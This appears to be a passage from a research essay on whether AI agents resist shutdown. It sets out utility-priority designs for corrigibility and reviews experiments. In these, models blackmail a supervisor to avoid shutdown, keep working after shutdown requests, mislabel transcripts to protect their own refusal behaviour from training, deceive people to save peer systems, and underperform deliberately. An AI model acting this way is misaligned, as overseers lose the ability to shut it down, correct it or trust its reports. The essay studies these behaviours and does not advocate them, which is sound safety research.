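The remaining approach lets the agent compare the branches but ranks deference so far above the task that no gain in the task can outweigh it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) divides the agent's utility into five parts, highest priority first: waiting for approval, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The weights on these parts are far enough apart for the safety parts to outweigh the task.

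For truthfulness, the condition is $\alpha_3 > \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5$, where $\alpha_3$, $\alpha_4$ and $\alpha_5$ are the weights on truth, reversibility and the task, and task utility stays between $-B$ and $B$. With weights of 4, 3 and 1 and a $B$ of 1, an agent that lies loses 8 on truth, because its truth score falls from +1 to −1. It could gain at most 3 from reversibility and 2 from the task. If task utility could range from −10 to 10, a lie might gain it 23 and the guarantee would fail, so the task reward must have a limit. Nayebi proves that, under such conditions, the best policy in a single-round off-switch game is always to wait for approval, preserve the switch and say only true things. When the agent has learned its utilities imperfectly, the possible rate of failure grows in proportion to the error.

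Benavoli and colleagues give the shutdown instruction absolute priority, so they don't need to limit the task reward. A finite penalty for evading shutdown, say 1,000, stops working when evasion is worth more than that. They therefore drop the Archimedean property of ordinary utilities, by which enough of a small good outweighs any large one. They acknowledge that an agent would find it hard to learn from examples of people's choices that it should value shutdown only when people request it.

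If obeying a shutdown command matters infinitely more to an agent than its task, the agent would abandon the task for even a tiny improvement in its chance of obeying. Soares and colleagues had the same worry about an agent that preserves its shutdown behaviour "at all costs". Nayebi's design is less exposed to this problem because the agent gets its full score for deference just by waiting.

Strict priorities protect people from manipulation only if the prioritised scores cover manipulation. Nayebi's truth score measures whether each of the agent's statements is true, and the off-switch score measures whether the switch would work if someone used it. Running the lenient tests from the persuasion example lowers neither score, so an agent whose task reward favoured going ahead could run them and wait for the overseer to approve.

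## Do present AI systems behave as the theory predicts?

The inequality for when an agent gains from manipulation predicts that it will interfere with its shutdown more often if it would lose more by stopping or believes it has more influence, and less often if interfering has greater downsides for it. A strict maximiser would switch abruptly from never interfering to always interfering. Language models, which run most of today's AI agents, choose their replies partly at random and may judge the same situation differently each time, so we should expect their rate of interference to rise gradually.

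A good test would change one of these quantities and hold the others fixed. Most experiments have instead measured how often models interfere with shutdown in a single set-up. A high rate could mean that the model expects to lose something by stopping, but the model may also have misread its instructions, played a part in a story, or recognised that it was being tested.

The difference between tampering with a shutdown mechanism and manipulating a person also matters, because a model could be prone to one without the other.

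### Blackmail in a fictional company

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues put language models to work in simulated companies. In the best-known scenario, which Thorstad recounts, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 could work out from fictional e-mails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

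This is manipulation by pressure, and the scenario makes it unusually attractive because the secret gives the model a lot of influence and using it takes one message.

Notebookcheck's *Anthropic’s Opus 4 model resorts to blackmail* reports that the model resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs, a figure from the system card (a developer's report on its tests of a new model) that Anthropic published in May 2025. In those runs, the e-mails said that the replacement shared the model's values. According to the card, blackmail was more frequent when the e-mails implied that the replacement had different values. The theory predicts an increase, because a successor with different values makes shutdown worth less to the model. But the rate could have risen by at most 16 points, to 100%, so most of the blackmail didn't depend on a difference in values.

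Lynch and colleagues found similar behaviour in models from different companies. They gave the models no explicit goal and told them that the replacement had exactly the same goals and that the only reason for the change was better performance. Most models still used blackmail. An agent that cared only about its job should have welcomed a successor that would do it better. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) argues that a pure maximiser would have been indifferent, and that the models were responding to a threat to themselves. On this account, a model normally deals with threats by complying, and turns to coercion when complying can't remove the threat.

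The models' written reasoning suggests some simpler explanations. Some models doubted the assurance about the successor's goals because they couldn't verify it. Suppose continuing is worth 100 to a model, and replacement is worth 110 if the assurance is true and 0 if it is false. The model then prefers to continue unless it is more than about 91% confident in the assurance. Other models reasoned that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be a mistake, and some simply asserted that self-preservation was critical. A model that values its own operation has a value gap even if its successor would do identical work. The result counts against the assumption that these models value only the task, but it doesn't show that the value gap is irrelevant.

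Models also resorted to blackmail when the company's plans conflicted with the goal in their instructions. Without such a conflict or a threat of replacement, they should have no reason for blackmail. However, *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* cites a 2025 study by Gomez in which two models gave coercive replies without a goal conflict or an imminent threat to their autonomy. A value gap can't easily explain those replies. Role-play might, since a model trained on many stories could treat a conveniently discovered affair as a cue for blackmail.

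The role-play explanation fits another result less well. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail significantly more often when it treated the scenario as real in its written reasoning. The Hofstadter-Mobius paper argues that this belief shouldn't matter to an optimiser, but the inequality implies that it should. If the e-mails are fictional, no shutdown is coming and there is no supervisor to influence, so the model gains nothing by making a threat. Still, a model that behaves better when it suspects a test would show the same pattern. Lynch and colleagues observed what the model seemed to believe but didn't control it, so the comparison can't separate these explanations.

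### Unfinished tasks

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) studied interference with a shutdown mechanism in *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*. They asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems, then told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

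Schlatter and colleagues also varied what they told the models about shutdown. Telling the models to comply reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When they added that the model should comply even if this interfered with its task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. This fell to 2% when they said shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". *Existential Indifference* (2026) gives a higher maximum for these experiments, 97% under explicit instructions not to interfere, presumably because the instruction was worded or placed differently.

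If the models were trying to do what the user wanted, these instructions changed the value gap. In the original prompt, the user wants answers to the problems, and stopping early means fewer answers. Once the user also asks for compliance, a model that keeps working disobeys part of the request.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind (2025) tested a similar set-up, mainly on the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, a stricter measure than Schlatter and colleagues used. Gemini complied in 7% of runs when the instructions didn't mention shutdown and in 84% when it was told to comply. It complied in all 1,000 runs when the instructions made clear that shutdown took precedence over the task and explained how to carry it out. With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied every time.

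All three models always complied when they were asked to shut down only after finishing their task. The theory predicts this, because a model that has finished loses nothing by stopping. But finishing the task also removes the conflict between the user's two instructions, so the result is equally good evidence that ambiguity caused the resistance.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda kept the clear instructions but told the models that they would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. Compliance stayed at 100%. If these models had valued their own survival highly, some of them should have resisted.

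Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that ambiguous instructions explain the models' resistance to shutdown better than a survival drive does. Researchers on both sides of the exchange now largely agree that the models resisted in order to finish the task.

The theory doesn't assume a survival instinct, so this challenges it less than it may seem to. A trained tendency to complete tasks could serve as $U_N$, and the instrumental incentive would follow from it. That incentive was weak enough that a sentence or two of clearer instructions outweighed it. People can add such instructions when the goal comes from their own prompt and they have foreseen the conflict. The same instructions might not work on a goal the model had acquired in training, which neither experiment tested.

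Thorstad gives several reasons not to conclude from Schlatter and colleagues' results that future AI will resist shutdown when continuing would be catastrophic. Their experiment used a single, harmless task, and clearer instructions removed the effect. Most of the resistance that survived an instruction to comply came from Grok 4, which other researchers already considered unusually risky. He is right that the experiment is weak evidence about catastrophes. But he suggests that the results for the other twelve models might count as evidence against widespread resistance, which seems too generous, because GPT-5 and o3 resisted in roughly nine runs out of ten when they had no instruction to comply.

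### Does it matter how far the agent has got?

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) tested how seven models responded to shutdown requests inserted at different points in recordings of software agents at work. It used six kinds of request, for a planned total of 63,000 tests. The recordings came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from the authorised operator.

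Models failed to comply with shutdown in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. A model failed to comply if it postponed or refused the shutdown, or carried on with the task.

The theory's prediction about progress depends on how an agent scores its work. Unlike the parcel delivery agent, one that keeps credit for finished work has less to lose near the end. An agent that gets credit only for a submitted result might have most to lose just before submission, when success is nearly certain. The rates of non-compliance don't clearly favour any of these:

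| Position of the request in the recording | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest | 0.3% | 4.0% | 1.2% |
| Around the middle | 0.8% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| Latest | 1.2% | 1.9% | 1.5% |

On SWE-bench, the rate rose unevenly as the task progressed, and models more often justified continuing by saying they had nearly finished. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 1.6% to 6.1%. On Terminal-Bench, the rate fell. Much of the fall came from Qwen 3.8 27B, which went from 21.6% to 2.9%, largely because it became less likely to call the request suspicious. Excluding all responses that called the request suspicious, the Terminal-Bench rate rises from 1.1% at the start to 3.5% around the middle, then falls to 1.6%. On SWE-chat, progress made almost no difference.

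Position is also a rough measure of progress, because it counts messages rather than completed work. An agent three-quarters of the way through its messages may have finished the job or still be stuck on its first idea.

Comparing types of request gives better support for the theory. One request was a notice that the team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the model's changes, which removes most of the reason to finish. It produced the least non-compliance on all three sets of recordings (0.5%, 1.1% and 0.3%), even though it contained no explicit order to stop. A scheduled shutdown, which leaves open whether the work is still wanted, produced 1.0%, 6.4% and 1.2%. However, Biyani and colleagues caution that the requests differ in several ways at once. In a version without signatures, an emergency halt from a human overseer produced the least non-compliance.

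That version also shows how much depends on whether models trust the request. The researchers ran it on the benchmarks, and in a further test they hid shutdown requests in files and query results that the agent read during its work. An agent should ignore these hidden requests, because anyone able to edit a file could have written them. On Terminal-Bench, the results were:

| Model | Non-compliance with signature check | Non-compliance without it | Hidden requests that stopped the agent |
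|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5, an Anthropic model, ignored nearly a quarter of the unsigned requests but complied almost every time it could check a signature. This looks like caution about impostors rather than resistance to shutdown. When models in earlier experiments couldn't check who was asking, some of their apparent resistance may therefore have been suspicion. Gemini 3.1 Pro's apparent compliance is less meaningful because it also stopped for most of the hidden requests.

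Doubts about authority don't explain all of the non-compliance, since 61% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat came after the model had checked the signature and learned it was valid. Some of these may be mistakes about the format, because in 18.5% of the non-compliant responses with a stated reason, the model agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing. In about a quarter, it said the task came first. For example, Kimi K3 verified one scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it hadn't yet submitted its finished fix.

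ShutdownMod measures whether models obey a request that has already arrived. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never making the request would get a perfect score. An agent with the joined function could do this. Low rates of disobedience on this test are therefore good news about obedience but provide almost no evidence about manipulation.

### Misleading people about consequences

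Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, designed a test closer to the slanted reports in the theory. They ask a model to judge whether a new system should replace the one in use, telling it that it is either the current system or the candidate. The model shows a bias if it invents drawbacks of switching when it would be replaced but dismisses equivalent drawbacks when it would be the replacement. Changing the model's role changes what it stands to lose but not the merits of the upgrade, as a test of the value gap should. The test doesn't vary the model's influence or the downside to the model of slanting its advice.

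The clearest evidence that stakes affect honesty comes from an experiment that doesn't involve shutdown. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) asked models to label whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. The other model had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". The researchers kept the transcripts the same and varied the stated consequences of the label.

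When told that a correct label would be used to train future models not to refuse in this way, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When told that the wrong label would have this effect, it gave the wrong label 16.7% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were 74.4% and 3.3%. Both models were much more likely to give a false report when it would protect behaviour they approved of.

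Adding an option to decline reduced the share of wrong labels to 4.4% for Mythos Preview and 16.7% for Opus 4.8. This also fits the incentives, since declining already keeps the correct label out of the training data and the model therefore has less to gain from a false one.

The effect was much weaker in models from other companies. GPT-5.5 gave the wrong label 11.1% of the time when a correct one would discourage refusals. But Lynch and colleagues had chosen transcripts about mass surveillance and distress in AI systems, which Claude models tend to treat as moral issues. Other models might mislabel transcripts about other subjects as often as Claude models mislabeled these.

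The value a model gives up by stopping need not concern the model itself. OECD's *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders* (2026) describes research at two Californian universities in which models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, without being instructed to, deceived people to keep them from shutting down other AI systems. The theory could explain the deception if the models placed some value on the other systems, but role-play could also explain it.

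Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that goals in the prompt significantly influenced how deceptively GPT-5 behaved. In some tests, GPT-5 deliberately performed badly to stop people from removing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. The same kind of instrumental reasoning can lead an agent to avoid shutdown, which would take away all of its capabilities.

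### Where current models stand

Blackmail has become much less common in the original tests, at least among Anthropic's models. Lynch and colleagues note in their 2026 follow-up that the company has reported substantial progress. Training could reduce blackmail by making models averse to it in particular, without closing the value gap. The labelling results show that a model can still mislead people in other ways when it objects to the consequences of being truthful.

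When Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could check the signature, they failed to comply in at most 0.3% of ShutdownMod tests on any set of recordings. The companies that made them have since released newer models, whose behaviour is harder to interpret. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that the model's awareness of being evaluated limits what the company's tests can establish, and that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the AI news publication Transformer, Astra mentioned being tested much more often in its written reasoning than its predecessor did. Since Astra also writes out less of its reasoning, it may recognise tests even more often than those mentions suggest.

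Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". Anthropic raised the rating because it was less certain after incidents in cybersecurity tests, not because of evidence about shutdown.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that in a third of the runs where Gemini failed to comply immediately, it wondered whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. When the instructions had told it in advance to comply, the share rose to 89% of the remaining failures. Gemini may have resisted because it thought getting past the notice was the real challenge. In the blackmail scenario, by contrast, Claude Opus 4 behaved better when it didn't believe the situation was real. We therefore can't correct for test recognition just by assuming true rates of misbehaviour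 are higher than measured ones.

Realistic tests can reduce the problem. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate how likely each ShutdownMod transcript was to come from an evaluation. The average estimate was 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench, but 0.79 for SWE-chat, close to the 0.81 the same judges gave transcripts of real use. Four of the seven models tested, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, had no recorded failures on SWE-chat. These results are harder to attribute to models behaving well because they recognised a test, although the judges' scores don't measure what the tested models themselves recognised.

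A case from inside OpenAI doesn't have this problem because it wasn't a test. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports (*得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启*, 2026) that an internal model working as a researcher's assistant read in a chat that a system update would shut down its instance. The model considered arranging its own restart but dropped the idea. It then saved handover notes, warned the researcher about the interruption, and asked for a missing access key. The researcher supplied the key, and the model moved itself to the new set-up.

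The model influenced a person to keep working, but it did so openly, and the researcher could have said no. Asking was easy and likely to succeed, so even an agent with a large value gap would have had little to gain from deception. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said the behaviour didn't amount to misalignment, but that a model that considers and prepares for its own shutdown could make other misalignment incidents more serious.
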